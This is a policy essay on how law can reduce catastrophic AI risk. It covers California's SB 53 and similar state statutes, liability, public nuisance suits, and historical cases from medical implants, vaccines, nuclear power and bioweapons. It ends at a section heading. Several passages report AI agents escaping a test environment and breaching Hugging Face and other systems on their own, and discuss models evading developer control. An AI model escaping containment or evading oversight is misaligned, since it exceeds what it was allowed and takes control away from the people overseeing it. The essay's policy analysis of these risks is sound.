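# How law can reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and what lawyers can do

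## What the question is, and the legal terms it needs

The legal control of catastrophic AI risk covers the statutes, government powers, lawsuits, contracts and company rules that affect whether the most capable AI systems cause very large harm. It concerns a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose models. These models are software that learns from enormous amounts of data and can then write, program, answer scientific questions and operate other software. People in the field call the most capable ones "frontier models". Much of the law that binds these companies is far older than they are, and legislators have only recently written rules with them in mind. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first American safety statute for frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January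 2026, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. People still disagree about whether such rules can change how companies develop advanced AI, and which kinds of rule could.

### The harms, and one statutory definition

An AI model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a cyberattack large enough to shut down hospitals or payment systems, or it could escape human control. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. On weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which a recent model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill, and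 researchers do not know how much difference a model makes.

The use of AI in cyberattacks has advanced faster. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The review covers evidence from before December 2025, and by then nobody had reported an AI system conducting a whole attack in the real world. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* that the agents did this on their own.

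In the review, "loss of control" means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This is much larger than an escape from a test environment. Some experts think it could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

Legislators who want to regulate very large harm have to decide how large. The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of the following in that incident:

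- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute's wording, a fall in a company's share price is not property damage. Harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents does not count either, nor does a cyberattack that a person directs throughout, using the model as a tool.

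The statute uses a second cutoff to determine which companies it covers. It treats a model as a frontier model if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a company that trains one is a frontier developer. Lawyers call this kind of cutoff a compute threshold. The amount of computation is only a rough indicator of what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before training begins, when it can't yet estimate the model's abilities.

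### Kinds of legal rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a government agency makes using power that a statute gives it. For example, the California statute SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations that accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

Judges also make law, by deciding cases that later judges follow. Most American tort law developed this way. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages. Usually the claim is for negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For some activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts impose strict liability, which makes defendants pay for the harm no matter how careful they were.

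A contract is a set of promises that the parties can enforce against each other, such as a cloud company's terms for renting out computers. A voluntary standard is not binding by itself, but it can acquire legal force, for example when a court takes it as evidence of what reasonable care requires or a legislature makes it compulsory. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier AI frameworks, which describe how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Most of this was voluntary, but SB 53 made the practice a legal duty for large developers in California.

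Rules also differ in when they apply. Ex ante rules apply before any harm occurs, such as a licence, a mandatory test or a duty to publish a safety plan. Ex post rules assign consequences afterwards, through damages, fines or prison. The drafter of an ex ante rule has to know beforehand which precautions matter. An ex post rule leaves that judgement to the company, which probably knows more, but it prevents harm only if the company expects to pay. A company is judgment-proof if a court could award more than it can pay, and the excess does not deter it.

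Some legal devices have features of both. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It usually follows a past wrong but governs future conduct. A safe harbor is a legal rule that exempts those who meet stated conditions from liability or prosecution, so precautions taken early give protection later. Under several proposals, an independent verification organization (a private auditor that the government licenses or recognises) would check whether a developer has met the conditions.

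### Where law can act

*Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) asks whether regulators should focus upstream, on research and development, or downstream, on particular uses. Regulators have more than two points to choose from, because a model passes through several parties and stages before it can hurt anyone.

| Point | What happens there | Who acts | Typical legal tool |
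|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | A few suppliers make the hardware, and cloud companies rent it out | Export-licensing agencies; suppliers | Export control, supply contract |
| Training | A developer runs tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months | Legislatures and the regulators they empower | Duties above a compute threshold |
| Internal use | Staff and AI agents inside the company work with the model | Regulators, directors, investors, employees who report wrongdoing | Reporting duty, whistleblower protection, company law |
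| Release | The company sells access or publishes the model for download | Regulators, auditors, standard-setting bodies | Disclosure duty, safety test, standard |
| Use by customers | Businesses and individuals put the model to work | Developers, sector regulators, prosecutors | Terms of use, sector rules, criminal law |
| Aftermath of harm | Victims and officials look for someone to answer for it | Injured people, attorneys general, judges, insurers | Damages, penalties, injunctions |

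The top row has attracted special attention since *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained why computing power is easier to govern than data or ideas. Officials can detect, count and withhold large stocks of chips, and few firms produce the chips. Governments already restrict exports of the machines that print the most advanced ones (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

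Internal use is the easiest row to forget. A law that applies only on sale or publication does not cover a model that a company keeps for itself, even if the company runs hundreds of the model's agents on its servers. Release matters because once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, neither the developer nor a court can recall the copies.

Opponents of frontier regulation, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, hold that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, replies that other fields normally have rules at several stages of a product's life. Cars, for example, are subject to design rules for the maker and traffic law for the driver. Frontier rules would therefore not be unusual, but regulators may still be unable to write good ones for a technology that its makers do not fully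 understand.

### One theft, followed through the law

Suppose intruders break into an AI developer in California and copy the weights of an unreleased model. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The thieves run it abroad and use it to attack a payment network. Businesses lose $2 billion, but nobody is hurt.

The event is imaginary, but related events are real. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, October 2026) described attackers who take over other people's models and use them to plan and carry out break-ins. A month earlier, American security agencies had accused six China-based firms of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale (*NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, eSecurity Planet, 2026). The method, distillation,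 involves training one model on another's answers, so a copyist gets much of the ability without access to the weights.

*Chips and computing power.* Export controls might keep the thieves from training such a model, but do little to stop them from running one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the thieves rent their chips, the cloud company's contract may let it cut them off, but the company would first have to notice what they are doing.

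An ex ante duty to guard the weights would do the most good during training, before there is anything to steal. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights and to follow that description, but the developer chooses the measures. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

*Internal use.* The theft happens at this stage. SB 53 requires the developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the definition of that risk covers a developer's storage of a model. However, the definition's clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, then, the developer must report the $2 billion loss under this statute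 if the thieves let the model run unsupervised, but not if they steered it.

Duties triggered by releasing a model do not apply, because the developer never released this one. Its terms of use bind only customers, so they do not bind the thieves. Criminal law covers the thieves, but prosecutors would have to identify them and then persuade another country to extradite them.

*Aftermath.* The thieves are probably judgment-proof or out of reach, so the businesses sue the developer. In negligence, they must prove that it took too little care to protect the weights and that this caused their loss. A published security standard would help them show what adequate care required. If a court applied strict liability, they would not have to prove a lack of care. They must also have standing, which in American federal courts requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. A business that lost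 money has standing, but a citizen who merely fears the next theft generally does not. The developer may respond that it met the terms of a safe harbor, if the legislature has created one, or plead preemption, the doctrine under which federal law displaces state law.

A state attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss. One basis for such a suit is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, which a public authority can ask a court to end. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance over the Hugging Face breach and asked for an injunction. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

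### The claim and the doubt

The case for law rests on how few parties are involved. A handful of firms build frontier models, and they depend on identifiable suppliers, investors and courts. Legal duties on those firms, or on the parties they depend on, could therefore change what they build, how fast they build it and with what safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that needs that much money cannot easily hide from its lenders and investors. In mid-2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that "only a few" companies could carry out a frontier training run, and put the frequency of such runs at once or twice a year.

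The suppliers are fewer still. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each layer on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography scores 10,000, and advanced chip packaging, where one firm does about 90% of the work, scores 8,100. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, roughly the score of a market split equally among nine firms. That last figure measures who serves customers, not who can train at the frontier, so it doesn't refute the claim. But the scores do suggest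 that control is most concentrated among the suppliers. The most important suppliers are outside the United States, where American courts and competition authorities have little direct power over them.

One reason to doubt this is that law is slow, national and written for known harms. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that concentration makes control feasible today but argues that the opportunity is closing. He cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about a ninth of that in two years at the low estimate, and less than a three-thousandth at the high estimate. A threshold that a legislature leaves unchanged for two years could therefore miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. The range is so wide that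 nobody can say how often the threshold has to change. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the judgement that oversight already lags behind development, though that is opinion rather than measurement.

National governments are limited in what they can do about the imagined theft, because everything after the break-in happens abroad. Most have also done little to prepare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public documents from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A government without such arrangements may first learn of a stolen model from the people it harms.

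Unfamiliar harms are hard to regulate partly because of timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma: a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits for proof. California acted early by most standards, and its statute had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

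## Whether law can change the course of a technology

Six months is too short to judge a statute, but other technologies have longer legal histories, and economists have measured law's effects on some of them. Law has changed the course of several technologies, sometimes in ways that no legislator intended. But Richard Posner, an American federal judge, thought it was contributing little to the control of catastrophic risks. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he wrote that this was partly because too few lawyers and judges were comfortable with scientific questions.

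It can do this in at least five ways:

- It changes costs. A company that must pay for accidents earns less from a dangerous product, and a company with a guaranteed market earns more from a useful one.
- It forbids an activity, or requires a licence for it.
- It forces information out, for example by making companies report accidents they would rather keep quiet about.
- It causes delay. An agency that takes three years over a permit holds the project back for three years even if it says yes.
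- It redirects research towards safer designs.

One rule often does several of these things. A licensing rule, for example, makes applicants pay for lawyers and engineers, wait, and hand over information. The five are still worth separating because they fail for different reasons. A ban fails if nobody can detect a breach, while a liability rule can deter too much and drive away companies that did nothing wrong.

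### Lawsuits and medical implants

The second kind of failure happened to American makers of medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants began to fail in many patients. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. These suppliers had always told device makers that testing the implants was not the suppliers' job. After the lawsuits, a growing number of them stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

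Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of the lawsuits using American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with other medical devices before and after 1990. The other devices show roughly what would have happened to implants without the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of those devices.

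To test whether patients' fear of implants explained the decline in patenting, Galasso and Luo compared American manufacturers with foreign ones, which faced the same fearful patients but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Patenting by American firms fell significantly relative to patenting by foreign firms, which suggests that the loss of supplies caused much of the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

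Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not estimate how many injuries patients avoided because there were fewer new implants, so we cannot tell from the study whether the lawsuits did more harm than good. They write that the same thing could happen again where large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small customers, the harms are hard to predict, and the customers would go bankrupt if sued. They name artificial intelligence as a natural example.

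Liability does not always discourage invention. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also did more research, though this is only a correlation. Their earlier work found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Fear of lawsuits probably makes doctors want equipment that prevents injuries, so liability redirects research toward such equipment, which is the last of the five ways.

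*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that medical-device firms that faced lawsuits introduced fewer new products, as did other firms selling the same type of device, but patenting did not slow. If AI developers responded like this, liability would hold back releases while research continued inside the companies. That would help reduce risks from customers' use of AI but do little about the risk of a model escaping from its developer.

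### Vaccines

Law can also encourage research. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004) studied three American policies meant to increase vaccination or keep vaccines on the market. A compensation fund announced in 1986 protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Each policy made it more profitable to develop new vaccines against the diseases it covered.

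Finkelstein counted new clinical trials (tests in humans) for 32 diseases from 1983 to 1999 and compared the six that the policies affected with the rest. Each affected disease gained 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, against an average of 0.5 before the policies, which she describes as a 2.5-fold increase. New approvals also rose, but only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years.

The increase was uneven across the vaccines that the compensation fund covered. Between the first four years of the data and the last four, yearly trials rose from 0.25 to 2.75 for diphtheria and tetanus and from 0.5 to 2.25 for pertussis, but hardly changed for polio and did not change for measles, mumps and rubella. Manufacturers often combine the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccines, and Finkelstein usually counted a trial of a combination once for each disease, so the two large rises probably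 include some of the same trials. The overall increase is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that protection from lawsuits encouraged research.

She also found no detectable effect on patents or animal testing, the earlier stages of research. Companies took more existing ideas into human trials, but she judged most of this extra work socially wasteful because the companies were mainly competing for one another's customers. Paying AI developers to work on safety may likewise produce more of what they already know how to do.

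### Nuclear power

American nuclear power is the usual example of regulation stifling a technology. In the 1960s, utilities could finish a plant in 40 to 60 months. By the late 1970s, reactors of the same types usually took 150 to 200. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus which found that costs, in 2010 dollars, rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Construction times and costs rose even though Congress had capped the industry's liability for accidents.

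The best evidence against the regulators is that rules changed while nuclear plants were being built. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. The 1971 court decision in *Calvert Cliffs* forced the Atomic Energy Commission to revise its regulations and affected 88 reactors. At the median, plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

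Construction costs rose less in other countries than in the United States. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which summarizes the Lovering study, covers 349 reactors in seven countries and calls the United States an outlier. The institute is pro-nuclear and employed two of the study's three authors. In South Korea, costs fell for decades, but a single utility designed, built and owned the country's reactors and built the same design repeatedly. The comparison shows that reactors need not become more expensive, but it can't show that regulation made American reactors expensive.

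*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) accused the Lovering study of choosing its data selectively and of relying on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) answered that the critics had confused several measures of cost. The omission of interest matters particularly for law, because a builder who has borrowed billions pays for every month of waiting, so overnight costs miss much of the harm that delay does. Pielke argues that because the figures exclude interest, the jump after Three Mile Island must come from physical rework and redesign.

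A second argument is about what the extra money was spent on. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, blames regulation for the growth in this kind of work. But the accounts list a redesign as engineering whether a regulator demanded it or the first design was bad. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* says that changes in safety rules could explain some of the excess. It also reports the surprising finding that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one.

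Two plants suggest that management mattered a lot. St. Lucie-2 in Florida, one of the last reactors of that era, took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, while other reactors of the time were in trouble. The recently finished Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia cost about $35 billion. The Department of Energy blamed faulty components, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and a workforce with no recent experience. That inexperience followed a 30-year gap in construction, so earlier regulation may be partly responsible for Vogtle's cost too.

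On this evidence, regulation raised costs substantially, but nobody has established how much of the increase it caused. Whether it also made reactors safer is a separate question, and *Uranium Triangle* (2022) points out that the debate has mostly been about cost.

### A ban that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972. Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed such weapons on a huge scale. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

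The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors, even though a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory. A government that suspected a breach could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty therefore included no way to force governments to disclose information, which was a flaw in its design rather than in prohibition itself. The treaty was not the reason the United States gave up biological weapons, since President Nixon had announced that decision in 1969, before the treaty existed.

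### Objections, and how far the replies go

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a general obstacle now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and their customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This goes further than the evidence dilemma, because it adds that changing course gets harder while everyone waits.

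Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse, and to look hard for mistakes. In law, this favours collecting information early and keeping heavier measures in reserve. Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, where a rule should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. In nuclear power, however, officials could easily revise the rules, and their revisions made builders tear out finished work. Revisions may disrupt AI less, because a training run lasts weeks or months and a new rule can apply only to the next model. But changing the rules for the next model does not help with one whose weights a developer has already published.

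Companies may also move abroad. The implant lawsuits shifted invention towards foreign firms, relative to American ones. But the foreign firms were better off because they had other suppliers, whereas an AI developer that moved would still need chips from the same few companies. Legislators can also impose duties on companies that sell in their country, so that a company gains nothing by leaving unless it gives up its customers there. Those duties would not apply to a developer that moved abroad and used its model only internally.

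International competition is a harder problem, because a rival already in another country can carry on without moving. In nuclear power, for example, China's generation has grown by almost 800% in two decades, from a very low base, while American output has been flat. Fist and colleagues want rules that do not systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories and countries. They also want to extend the American lead over China to allow time to manage the risks. A duty to protect model weights from theft serves both aims. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could require this protection before companies train more powerful models. A compulsory pause that binds only one country does not serve both aims, so its supporters have to argue that the safety is worth the lost lead, or that the rival will agree to stop too.

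Finally, some critics fear that rules protect the companies that already dominate, because a large firm can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A rule written around today's methods may also keep out a safer one. South Korea, for example, controlled the cost of its reactors by freezing a single design, but a freeze excludes better designs as well as worse ones. Drafters can address the first problem by exempting small developers, as SB 53's compute threshold does in practice, and the second by requiring a result without prescribing how to achieve it. The exemption is a fairly convincing answer. Requiring a result works only if someone can measure it, and regulators have no measure of safety for frontier models as settled as a crash test is for cars.

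### What experts expected in early 2025

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy which measures would give developers a reason to reduce catastrophic risk. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published their study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, on 25 March 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see anonymous feedback from the group between rounds. The three rounds took place in January and February 2025 and covered 11 categories of measure.

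| Position | Categories |
|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits; government restrictions on particular actors; mandatory safety standards |

The panel rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and its doubts about feasibility grew by the final round. Participants thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, which must have lowered the ratings of any measure that needs federal power. The low ranking of mandatory audits therefore does not mean that the panel thought audits would fail if Congress required them.

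Companies have a motive not to look for problems, which is one reason to favour incentives for disclosure. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analysed firms that could test themselves for pollution but feared that others would use the findings against them. They argued that the conventional remedies were inadequate and that fines should depend on how hard a firm had investigated. An AI developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities faces much the same problem. RAND's suggestions include structured disclosure programmes and safe harbours for researchers.

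The panel had only 24 people, and they answered before California passed SB 53 and well before the incidents of 2026. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that by October of that year, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. After reports about the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model, the Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary early government access to new models, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*

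The November elections then changed Congress. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which he thinks would be hard to get for a strong bill. The panel's feasibility ratings are probably out of date, at least for measures that both parties like, such as whistleblower protections. The panel's views on which measures are desirable may also have changed, but nobody has surveyed the same people again.

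A larger survey gives some reason to think that precautions matter. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things continued as they were, compared with five in a scenario with better mitigation. Catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far above the threshold in SB 53. The experts gave opinions about mitigation in general, and law is only one way to bring it about.

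### What AI developers have changed so far

Law's effect on AI companies so far is harder to judge. The clearest case is a privacy order, because the changes that followed it were public. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about a month later, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

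Law has not had as clear an effect on catastrophic risk from AI. Developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks before SB 53 required them to. The statute may stop a company from quietly dropping its framework, though this effect would be invisible. A framework is also a company's own account of its conduct. Big American companies often publish elaborate compliance programmes but seldom publish evidence that the programmes work.

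Lawsuits have more visibly led to payments than to changes in products. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts that in January 2026 Google and Character.ai, a company that offers role-playing chatbots, agreed to settle a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Character.ai had barred under-18s from open-ended chats two months earlier, while the suit was pending, but parents, journalists and regulators were also pressing the company, so it is unclear how much the suit contributed to the change.

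Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warns that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", the Harvard Gazette reports. American securities law requires companies to disclose important risks to investors, but Anthropic's leaders had already been giving similar warnings in public for years. The prospectus mainly adds legal consequences if the company misleads investors.

The largest change of 2026 is the one least attributable to law. In September OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models, citing safety concerns. California did not sue until November. OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected a suit, but that is a guess about what happened inside the company.

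To settle such questions, researchers would need a legal change that affected some firms but not similar ones, as Galasso and Luo had. SB 53's compute threshold creates a similar division, because developers just above it have different duties from those just below it. But there are so few developers near the threshold that even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

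## American state statutes for frontier developers, clause by clause

A drafter has to settle the compute threshold first, because it determines which companies have any duties. Three states have set it in much the same way, starting with California in SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois makes audits compulsory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in all three states.

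California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill took no account of whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting (Governor of California, 2024).

| Measure | Status | Main differences from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; annual audits; a working shutdown switch |
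| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours to report an incident |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028; higher penalties for repeat violations |

### Who has duties

SB 53 (full text in AGORA) applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. A company that intends to pass that threshold is therefore covered before its training run reaches it. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

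Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Engineers commonly estimate six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under SB 53's threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. SB 53 adds this later training to the original run, so a developer cannot avoid the statute by splitting the work into stages.

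The threshold can still miss a dangerous model in several ways:

- *Distillation.* A capable copy with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of a larger model's answers, needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. SB 53 does not mention distillation, and the larger model's computation is not obviously part of the smaller one's training.
- *Changes by someone else.* A company that downloads a frontier model and trains away its safeguards is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use 10^26 operations.
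- *Specialised models.* SB 53 covers only models with broad training data and general abilities. A model that learns from genetic sequences alone is outside the statute at any size, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.
- *Computation after training.* A developer can get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem. Only training counts towards the threshold.

The compute threshold can also cover harmless models. A developer that trains inefficiently or on poor data can use more than 10^26 operations and still produce a weaker model than a rival's smaller one. As chips get cheaper, ordinary business assistants will exceed a threshold that legislators set for the most advanced systems of 2025. Their developers would face a fairly light burden, since those below the revenue threshold mostly have to publish some basic facts with each release and report critical safety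 incidents.

The revenue test also has a gap, because a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing is not a large developer. It therefore needs no frontier AI framework, however advanced its model is. But the test counts affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company can't avoid it by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no income.

Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes an alternative to relying on computation alone. An expert group commissioned by Newsom proposed combining a model's measured abilities, its number of commercial users and its level of risk. This would cover the distilled model above, but a company would not know until after training whether the statute applied to it, and it might then dispute the test.

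SB 53 keeps a simple numerical threshold and requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the statute's definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature would have to pass an amendment to make any change. Letting the department change the threshold itself would be quicker but would allow officials to extend the statute to new companies without a legislative vote.

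### Which risks count

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, with its cutoffs of 50 people and $1 billion, also has exclusions. One covers information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" outside an AI model. This protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether it protects a developer whose model combines facts from forty published papers into a usable recipe for a pathogen. The facts are public but the recipe is not, so the exclusion probably does not apply, though a developer could argue otherwise.

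Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so the risk from the armed forces' lawful use of a model does not count as catastrophic under the statute, however severe it is.

Broad definitions are easier to defend in a law that requires disclosure than in one that prohibits conduct. According to the official digest on LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, so a vague definition could have kept a product off the market. Under SB 53, the definition mainly determines what a developer must assess and write about, so an error would matter much less.

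### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so a developer can satisfy this requirement on outside evaluation by promising to consider it case by case. This wording avoids writing today's methods into law, but it also lets developers comply with frameworks of very different strength.

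The developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that had promised to stop training at a certain level of danger could therefore drop the promise as it approached that level.

For each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. It may publish the summary at release, so officials get no time to read it first. A waiting period of, say, 30 days would give them time, but it would delay every release and achieve little unless someone had the power to object.

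The rules on internal use are looser. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter arguably has nothing to send.

SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. The law gives the attorney general no express right to see the original, whereas SB 1047 would have let him demand an auditor's unredacted report.

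### What developers must report, and how fast

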